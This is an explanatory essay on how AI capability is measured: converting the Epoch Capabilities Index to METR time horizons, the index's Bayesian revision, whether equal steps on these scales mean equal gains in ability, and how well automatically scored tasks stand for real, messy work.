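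Hours are a more intuitive unit than index points. Ho and colleagues looked for a relationship between their ability scores and METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models with both measurements, then tested it on the rest. The ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). The resulting conversion, in minutes, is

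time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is a model's ability on the paper's scale, where WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0. For three models, the conversion compares with METR's original estimates as follows.

| Model | Ability (C) | Converted horizon | METR's horizon, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 0.6 hours | 0.9 hours (0.5–1.6) |
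| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) |

All three converted values fall within METR's intervals, but this is a fairly easy test to pass, because the intervals are wide and some of these models may have been used to fit the line. The index did better than most single benchmarks. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few to compare. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten models.

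According to the formula, the horizon doubles each time ability rises by ln(2)/3.69, or 0.19 units. The two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 and 0.68 units below GPT-5. Epoch AI sets the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 index points, so a doubling corresponds to between 4.5 and 5.5 points, depending on which release is used. This agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling when the index was launched.

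The rule becomes less reliable well above GPT-5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 28. Starting from METR's original estimate for GPT-5 gives 64 hours, and starting from its later estimate of 3.6 hours gives 100. The two results differ only because METR changed its tasks. Both are far longer than the horizons Ho and colleagues used to derive the rule.

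A straight line may also be the wrong shape. METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Fithian concludes that lengthening a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the index tracks difficulty for AI, the number of index points per doubling of the horizon should differ between those two ranges.

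The index therefore has no unit of its own. Converting it to hours, METR's unit, relies on a correlation that holds only as long as progress on the index's benchmarks goes together with progress on METR's tasks. If a company trained a model that was much better at mathematics but no better at long software tasks, the model's index value would rise and the formula would wrongly give it a longer horizon.

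The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has published its own version of the index, which uses the same method but adds results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converts those values into time horizons, using estimates read from a chart because Anthropic did not publish the numbers. A point on Anthropic's version may not match a point on Epoch AI's, because the added benchmarks change the estimates of benchmark difficulty and model ability.

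### The Bayesian version

The original fit gave one best value for each ability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or refitting the statistical model to many random resamples of the scores. In November 2026, it switched to a Bayesian statistical model, which starts with broad assumptions about every quantity and estimates the range of values that fit the scores. A model's published index value is now the average of that range, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

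*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says that switching to a Bayesian model makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete and plausible set of abilities, difficulties and slopes. If one AI model is ahead of another in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, it has a 90% probability of being the better one. The two models' uncertainty intervals may still overlap, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty often shifts both models' estimated abilities in the same direction.

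The intervals are relative to the two reference models, which have no uncertainty because the scale fixes them at 130 and 150. Uncertainty about the distance between them is instead included in the other models' intervals. For example, if that distance is uncertain by 10% in the raw results, a model whose central estimate is 24 points above GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 22 to 27 points above it, even if its raw lead over GPT-5 were known exactly.

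The new version also treats scores near the ceiling differently. The least-squares fit gave a miss of four percentage points the same weight everywhere. The Bayesian fit expects less scatter near 0 and 100%, with a standard deviation of

2s√(P(1 − P))

where P is the expected score and s is the standard deviation at 50%, estimated separately for each benchmark. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 4.4 points at an expected score of 95% and 2 points at 99%. A score of 95% then locates a model about 2.3 times less precisely than a score of 50%, instead of about five times less precisely under constant scatter. Near-ceiling scores have more influence as a result, which is reasonable if they really do vary less.

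Scores of exactly 0 or 100% are still hard to handle. The distribution that Epoch AI uses for the scatter can't produce them, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified this choice as a weakness. The log-odds are 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%, so replacing 100% with 99.99% instead of 99.9% would move Model 2 in the stitching example by 2.3 units.

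The Bayesian fit reduces the effect because it allows for scatter. With s at 10 percentage points and a slope of 1, a single perfect score would put a model about 4.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty with the first cutoff and 4.9 with the second. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that half unit corresponds to a little over two index points. A model's other scores would reduce the effect further, but less so for the strongest models, because they have the most perfect scores and the fewest informative ones.

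The switch also means that older index values may not be comparable with newer ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index value of 166, and Claude Fable 5.2's value of 174 came out a week after the new method. If the first figure came from the old fit, some of the eight-point difference could be due to the change of method. Epoch AI also refits all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's index value can change even if nobody has retested the model. A forecaster should therefore take a whole series from one version of the index instead of adding new values to an old chart.

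### Why the index needs new benchmarks

The index has no maximum, but it is calculated from benchmarks whose scores cannot exceed 100%. If the leading models scored 98 or 99% on all 41, a much better model could gain only a point or two on each. Its index value would then depend on a few remaining errors and on how the fit treats perfect scores.

Under the current inclusion rule, the index would stop before it reached that state. A model needs four scores between 10% and 90%, so one that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no index value. The rule prevents Epoch AI from publishing meaningless numbers for such a model, but the best models could be the first to drop out.

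New benchmarks therefore have to appear before models saturate the old ones, and be hard enough that the leading models still fail many items. The index thus depends on the efforts described in the earlier sections. It is cheap to compute because other people pay for the tests, and Esposito and Zhang expect too little investment under this kind of arrangement.

As with FrontierMath's tiers, nobody can tell how hard a new benchmark is for AI until some models do reasonably well on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

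Joining old and new benchmarks also requires models that have been tested on both. Developers have little reason to run this year's model on a test that last year's models nearly mastered, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmark. The estimated difference in their ability then depends on models from the years in between. Epoch AI keeps older tests in the index and has added scores for them from developers' reports, partly because a wider range of difficulty makes the ability estimates more precise.

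Developers may report only the results that flatter their models. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which include scores whether or not they are good. It can do less about models that developers have tuned to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind closed ones.

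### One ability or several?

The equation gives each model a single ability value, so it predicts that a more capable model will have a higher expected score than a less capable one on every benchmark. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, and whether a single number is useful depends on how closely they follow it.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one field is a good guide to its rank in another.

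Part of this agreement probably arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, which produces a correlation even between otherwise unrelated skills. Suppose that ability in mathematics and in coding each consist of a shared trend over time plus an unrelated part with half the trend's standard deviation. Across models from several years, the two abilities would have a correlation of 0.8. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be close to zero. A single number can therefore summarise years of progress well and still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a given job.

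Ho and colleagues found that the fitted curve matched the actual scores with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had concentrated on different skills.

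They also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, based on nearly the same data. Burnham used principal components analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, and found two. The first was close to the general ability in the index. The second was high for models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because this profile was common in Claude models.

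Similar differences remained in 2026. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates each model's ability only from the benchmarks in one field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the general index, two points below Astra, but 167 in software engineering, three points above it. A forecaster interested in AI that writes software would rank the two models differently from one who looked only at the general index.

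These values can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering, because Epoch AI scales each field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They would still show a sudden jump by one model in one field, or a gradual change in how one family of models compares with others. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a separate cybersecurity version needed a new joint fit with 34 additional benchmarks.

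The assumption of a single ability is harder to justify when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single ability can't explain both results, because it would rank a person and a model in the same order on both tests.

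An August 2026 extension of the index is meant to resolve this by modelling four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights for how much each ability counts towards its score, and each curve starts at the score a guesser would get. The fit includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. The four fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering tests.

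The four-ability version was much better than a single-ability version at predicting scores left out of the fit. It placed the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge, but below expert groups on abstract puzzles. That comparison was made just before GPT-6 Astra's large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so the human lead on puzzles may have since shrunk or disappeared.

The evidence that there is more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the fit had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities until the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that new models in a family usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human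 groups differently on the long tasks.

The fourth ability, for older question-answering tests, may reflect missing data as much as a distinct skill. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, so the fit's estimates of newer models' ability on them depend on its assumptions. Running current models on those tests would show whether the fourth ability is real, and would also link old and new benchmarks more firmly in the single index.

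## Whether equal steps on these scales are equal gains in ability

Five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the two measures show nearly the same progress on differently spaced scales. The leading models' horizons curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours, because they keep doubling, while their index values rise in nearly a straight line. As a result, progress looks explosive on the first chart but steady on the second.

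Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no available measure, including these two axes, captures AI capability well enough to show how fast it is growing.

### Why the shape of the curve is partly a choice

Lewis's first premise is that people want to answer questions about the sizes of gains, such as whether AI progress is speeding up or how much extra computing power improves ability. Answering these questions requires an interval scale. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero.

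The second premise is that existing measures can only rank abilities reliably. To interpret a score, we have to infer the skill that the test measures, and then infer the ability of interest from that skill. As long as both relations are positive, a higher score is evidence of greater ability. But to compare the sizes of two gains, we need both relations to be almost exact. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as someone who takes ten, because the time measures speed almost directly. Football ability has no such measure, and although speed helps a player, running 10% faster doesn't make them 10% better at football.

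The useful gains may also lie in different parts of a score's range for different tasks. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is still useless, so the useful gains are in the last percentage point. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, the useful gain is from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally.

Lewis concludes that whoever draws a chart of AI capability partly chooses its shape. In the following hypothetical example, a laboratory tests one new model a year on two benchmarks, and both ability scales fit the scores perfectly.

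| Year | Score on easier benchmark | Score on harder benchmark | Ability, scale 1 | Ability, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 4 | 16 |

Scale 1 uses the ordinary logistic curve with a slope of 1, and the benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3. Scale 2 replaces every ability C with E = 2^C and every difficulty D with B = 2^D, which turns the same curve into

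P = 1 / (1 + (B/E)^1.44)

The two scales predict identical scores for every model on both benchmarks, so more testing could not show which is right. Ability rises steadily on scale 1 and doubles every year on scale 2. The scales otherwise differ only in the benchmarks' curves, which are symmetrical and equally wide on scale 1. On scale 2, the curves are lopsided, and the harder benchmark's curve is four times as wide as the easier one's. Most researchers would choose scale 1 because it is simpler, but its simplicity is not evidence that ability rose steadily.

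### Winning odds and prediction error

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, come closer than most measures to having a real unit. The chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings, S:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A draw counts as half a win. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. The Elo equation has the same form as the logistic curve of item response theory, with an opponent in place of an item. Defining a player's strength as 10^(S/400), where S is the player's rating, gives a ratio scale known as Bradley–Terry strength. A player with zero strength always loses. Gaining about 120 rating points doubles a player's strength, and with it the odds of beating any given opponent.

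Researchers can rate AI models in the same way, for example by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Equal steps in these ratings multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, but they need not be equal gains in skill at the task. Suppose, as Lewis does, that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both apply for the same jobs. Employers who can detect a 1% difference in productivity will nearly always choose Alice. Employers who can detect only a 50% difference will choose her little more than half the time. Her lead over Bob in "job Elo" would be large in the first case and small in the second, although the difference in productivity is the same. Similarly, more discerning judges would spread the ratings of AI models further apart even if the models did not change.

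Even in games, a difference in winning odds may not match the difference in skill. The best chess programs never lose to people, which would make them infinitely stronger on the Bradley–Terry scale, but few players would call them infinitely better at chess. Most of the work that people want from AI doesn't involve an opponent.

A mathematics benchmark can serve as a model's opponent, with each solved item counting as a win. If one model solves six items out of ten and another solves four, the first has 1.5 times the pass rate and 2.25 times the odds of solving an item (6:4 against 4:6). Neither ratio measures how much better the first model is at mathematics.

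Prediction error is another measure with a real zero. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their average error falls very regularly as developers scale up training. Lewis compares it to reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly and which correlates weakly with intelligence. Someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent, and halving a model's prediction error doesn't necessarily double its other abilities. Those abilities can improve very unevenly as the error falls, as the threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* suggests.

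Measures of efficiency have the same weakness. A new training method that matches an older model with a tenth of the computing power is ten times as efficient. But it wouldn't necessarily produce a model ten times as capable if it used the same computing power as the older one.

### What the link function assumes

The logistic link function sets the intervals on the Epoch index. On any one benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as about the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of the idea that scores rise roughly in line with ability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. But with the straight line, going from 88% to 95% counts as less than a third of the gain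 from 27% to 50%.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for long-run trends. Another reasonable curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but leave the overall rise much the same. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so a chart of ranks looks similar too. This correlation is only partly reassuring, because ranks are a poor measure of progress. If a company released a hundred small updates instead of one large one, the final model would climb a hundred places instead of one, even though its abilities would be the same.

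A more important assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and width. Researchers can drop this assumption, but the scale then gives only the order of abilities, not the distances between them. Lewis doubts that the assumption holds, because real benchmark curves are only roughly S-shaped, and some are closer to an S than others.

The assumption matters especially because benchmark developers design their tests for the models of the day. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, progress could slow while scores kept rising at the usual pace. The statistical model is meant to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, but the correction works only if the assumed curve is right. Scale 2 in the example shows the opposite case, in which benchmarks cover wider ranges and ability grows faster than the scores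 indicate. Part of the dispute over whether AI progress accelerated in 2024 is about such changes in the tests.

Education researchers face a similar problem when they put tests for different school years on one scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. According to Lewis, some methods make children's progress seem to speed up as they go through school and others make it seem to slow down, and there is little evidence about which is right. These researchers have far better data than Epoch AI does. A test for people may have hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of test-takers, while the index has far fewer benchmarks and models.

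Sharper tests might not help. Lewis cites Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, who observed that the intervals come from the gradual rise in success around each item's difficulty. If every model above a certain ability solved an item and every model below it failed, the results would rank the models perfectly but give no information about the distances between them. It seems odd that a scale of real quantities would lose its units when the measurements improve. But a gradual curve may contain more information than a sharp threshold, if the variation in success reflects ability and not noise.

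### Hours and doublings

A time horizon has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but treating capability as proportional to hours leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this scale a single version update was a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

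The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the same update was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the same oddity arises whenever a quantity doubles, because it gains as much as it had gained in its whole history.

If capability is instead proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, every doubling is an equal gain, and METR's results look much like ordinary test scores. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The original tasks took people between one second and 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of a model's horizon would add about 6% of the tasks to those it solves, which roughly explains Lewis's figure. The real spread is not quite even, and the relation changes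 slope at a score of about 25%, where the tasks of under a minute end and longer ones begin.

Better models really can do exponentially longer tasks, and the trend is not just an artefact of the scoring. METR timed people independently of the AI systems, and could have found that the systems did no better on short tasks than on long ones. But METR's results rise roughly linearly when expressed as raw scores and exponentially when expressed as hours, and they can't show which of the two is proportional to ability.

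Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people. On his hypothesis, the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to that person's ability:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A more able person would then take a constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. This fits psychologists' finding that completion times vary multiplicatively, and the large gap in speed that METR found between outside contractors and a program's maintainers. If Lewis is right, a steady rise in AI ability would appear as an exponential rise on a scale measured in hours.

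The same numbers can also be read the opposite way, with time as the true measure of ability and both people and AI improving exponentially. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in maths would then have become many orders of magnitude better at maths. Lewis finds this implausible but treats the choice between the two readings as a matter of interpretation.

### Does each doubling add the same difficulty?

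Taking logarithms gives equal steps only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, who found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, tested this by putting a flexible curve f into METR's equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is a system's ability, β is a slope that all systems share, and t is human time. The function f is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) that can become steeper or flatter but can't go down. All systems share f, so it describes how human time translates into difficulty for AI in general. METR had tried a separate spline for each system, without success.

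A fuller version of the statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows related tasks to have similar difficulties. It also allows for repeated runs tending to succeed or fail together. All runs of a given system on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Flexible curves nearly always fit better than straight lines on the data used to fit them, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four groups, and used it to predict results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both spline versions beat the straight line on all of them. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the straight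 line and the splines gave almost the same success curves, so there is more reason to reinterpret old horizons than recent ones.

Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks on any scale of this kind. One, predictiveness, is the degree to which human time predicts AI success within a given range. Suppose one system has a horizon of 3 minutes and another has a horizon of 30. If the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the weaker system would solve 12% of 30-minute tasks and the stronger one 50%. If the log-odds fell by only 0.1 per doubling, as they might in a range where longer tasks are barely harder, the weaker system would solve 42%, so the tenfold difference in horizon would reflect only a small difference in performance. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole suite and is a weak predictor only within the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

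A scale is comparable if the same multiple means the same gain in ability everywhere on it. METR's scale isn't, because of the flat stretch. Its chart gives the easy tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes the same height as the much harder tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores α from their fuller version and rescaled them to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match had an R² of 0.996 and was visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and the ones they had computed themselves. A system's ability score depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's straight-line method seems to measure much the same overall ability, which it then converts into hours as if difficulty rose evenly with the logarithm of time.

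METR's chart may therefore be better evidence of steadily rising ability on its software tasks than of the exact number of hours at each point. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, and point out that the calculations don't use release dates. But the units of their ability scores also come from the logistic curve, so equal steps mean equal changes in the log-odds of solving a task in METR's suite, which doesn't resolve Lewis's doubts about ability in general.

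### The same ranking with different spacing

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows how much can depend on spacing that a ranking doesn't reveal. Zhu wanted to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. New models often cost about as much as the weaker ones they replace, so a price index has to allow for quality. Zhu estimated the ability of 782 models from benchmark scores, again with a logistic curve, and then used the estimates to explain posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026:

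ln(price) = constant + β · ability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of ability changes over time.

Ten benchmarks connected the older models to the newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years, and found such signs in six. One possible reason is that newer models had seen the questions in training, although models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu re-estimated all the abilities without those six benchmarks, the 496 models in the comparison ranked almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but prices now seemed to have fallen much more slowly.

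| Treatment of errors in ability | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly price fall without the six | Change in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 59% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards typical values | 53% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Average over random draws of plausible values | 40% | 29% | 0.17 |

A log point here is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of the price. Only the first two changes are statistically significant. Zhu had chosen the third treatment in advance, but it weakens the estimated relation between price and ability, which also reduces the effect of removing benchmarks. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct.

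A rank correlation can't detect this kind of change because it depends only on order. Abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a perfect rank correlation with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In Zhu's data, removing the six benchmarks changed the spacing so that the price difference associated with one standard deviation of ability fell from 1.00 to 0.48 log points, in an analysis that ignored errors in the ability estimates.

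However, the average ability of the models on sale rose by almost the same amount in both versions, 1.48 standard deviations with all ten benchmarks and 1.55 without the six, so a chart of average ability over time would have had a similar overall slope. The problem came from relating ability to another quantity, which forecasters also do when they convert index points into hours or economic value.

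Ho and colleagues earlier checked their own scale by leaving out random sets of benchmarks. In 100 trials, the estimated yearly rise in ability mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 in the full data. This suggests the average pace doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But random omissions are a weaker test than Zhu's, which removed most of the benchmarks that linked the old and new parts of the scale.

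### The case for using the scales anyway

Epoch AI describes its index as linear. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as METR's time horizon, need not be linear in index points.

For benchmark scores, equal steps on the index are equal gains in an exact sense. If the logistic curve fits, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor at every level of the scale, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI also leaves release dates out of the fit, so the straight trend isn't built into the index. This partly answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't address the choice of benchmarks or the shape of their curves.

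The claim that equal steps are equally impressive is harder to defend. In a passage Lewis quotes, Ho and colleagues report that, on their scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. All three explanations are possible, and people's impressions are a weak standard for settling the matter.

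Some readers of Lewis's essay replied that the index and the horizon are the same thing in different units, and that taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the conflict. Lewis agrees that a logarithmic axis is often the practical choice for a chart, but says this doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm because it makes the scale approximately linear. An acceleration on that scale means the doubling time got shorter, whereas on a scale of hours even a constant doubling time is an acceleration.

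A forecast about task length avoids much of the problem. Predicting when AI will have a 50% chance of completing 160-hour software tasks doesn't require a scale of general ability, because hours already have a true zero and equal units. The forecaster still has to decide how to extend the trend. If the task length at which AI succeeds half the time was one, two and four hours in successive years, a straight line through the last two points gives six hours for the next year, while constant doubling gives eight. Later measurements can show which method predicts better, but no measurement could show in the same way whether ability "really" doubled.

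Lewis objects that such forecasts often postpone the difficulty. A forecaster may extend the trend to a horizon of one month and then assume that AI will transform the economy at that point. The forecast of the date might be sound, but the forecaster needs separate evidence that reaching a one-month horizon would have that effect.

Forecasts in hours still depend on how difficulty changes with length among tasks that nobody has tested. If difficulty levelled off again between 40 and 160 hours, a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time would predict growth that is too slow.

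### Claims that don't depend on the spacing

A claim about AI progress depends on the spacing of the scale if stretching or squeezing the scale, without changing the order of the models, could make the claim false.

Rankings and delays don't depend on how a scale spaces its levels. If a company's best model today is as capable as the leading model of eight months ago, the company is eight months behind on every scale that ranks models in the same order. Whether it is ten index points behind, or half as capable, depends on the scale's units. Forecasters can also compare how fast developers cover the same stretch of a scale. If one developer took six months to get from the level of GPT-4o to that of GPT-5 and another took twelve, the first was faster regardless of how the scale spaces the levels in between.

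Comparing one year's progress with the next year's depends on the choice of scale, because the two years cover different stretches of it. In the example with two benchmarks, the yearly gains are equal on scale 1 and keep doubling on scale 2. Anyone who claims that progress in general is accelerating therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale. They don't need one to claim that the time horizon's doubling time has shortened, because that claim is only about hours. It still depends on METR having measured those hours correctly.

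Lewis allows that people can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps without a proper scale. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, AI capability is surely closer to linear in the Epoch index than in the index raised to the 250th power. But such judgements can rule out only absurd scales and are little help in comparing gaps of similar size.

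Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol don't expand perfectly evenly, so thermometers based on them disagreed slightly, and it took a long exchange between theory and measurement to develop a better scale. Lewis thinks something similar could happen for AI but doesn't expect it soon. The thermometers roughly agreed from the start, whereas one AI measure rises in a straight line and another exponentially.

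Until there is a better scale, forecasters can calculate how uneven the units would have to be to overturn a claim. Suppose the yearly gain on an index rises by 20%, but a point in the newer part of the scale might represent a third less ability than a point in the older part. The true yearly gain could then have shrunk by a fifth. If the yearly gain on the index had risen fivefold, the same unevenness would still leave the true gain more than three times as large as before.

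## Whether the measures stand for real work

Even a scale with perfectly equal steps would measure only performance on the tasks used to build it. Forecasters usually want to know something else, such as how much of a software engineer's or a researcher's job AI can do. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to capture. Open-ended measures sacrifice some construct validity for scores that are cheap to produce and comparable over the years.

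Marking by hand would be slow, because METR runs each model on its tasks about a thousand times. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, the maintainers of one of METR's programs took about 3.5 minutes to grade each attempted repair to it. At that rate, a thousand attempts would take 58 hours, and a week-long project would take much longer to review than a small repair. Graders also disagree. The correlation between maintainers' grades was about 0.9, but between contractors' grades it was only 0.5 to 0.6. A marking program gives the same work the same score every time, which makes scores from different years easier to compare.

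A program can grade only some kinds of work. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks in METR's suite, and in most AI benchmarks, as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Someone has to define success for each task and supply all the information it needs. A manager who asks an employee to "sort out our onboarding" has given neither a definition of success nor all the necessary information.

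Developers also train their models on tasks of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds, which works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated where answers are harder to check. Measures that are scored automatically therefore tend to use the tasks on which AI improves fastest.

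METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their growing abilities translated into real-world impact.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues list four ways, besides automatic scoring, that their tasks differ from real work. The AI system never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to ration a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The environment mostly stays the same unless the system changes it.

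To find out how much such differences matter, two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features of messy real-world work. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI systems did worse on messy HCAST tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each extra messiness feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, AI systems would succeed 47 to 96 percentage points less often on a research paper than on an average task of the same length. The relationship can't stay linear that far, since success rates can't fall below zero, but the calculation gives an idea of how much tidier the suite's tasks are than a research paper. The effect may be smaller for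 other generations of models, because the researchers chose features that they expected to trouble the models of the time.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy groups. This is METR's main evidence that the trend isn't confined to tidy tasks. But the messier tasks are messy only by this suite's standards, and a program scored the work in both groups. The result can't show whether AI is improving as fast at tasks with 12 of the 16 messiness features.

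The critic Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have used the success rate on the messier half of its tasks as its main result, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. However, messier tasks also tend to be longer. If success rates on the shorter messy tasks rose by 40 points, they must have ended at 40% or higher, so the long tasks probably explain much of the low rate for the whole half. That rate would be a poor main result because it mixes the effects of length and messiness.

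### What automatic marking misses

A test can check whether code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows their conventions. METR reports that AI systems score substantially lower when METR grades their work holistically, as a reviewer would, instead of by algorithm.

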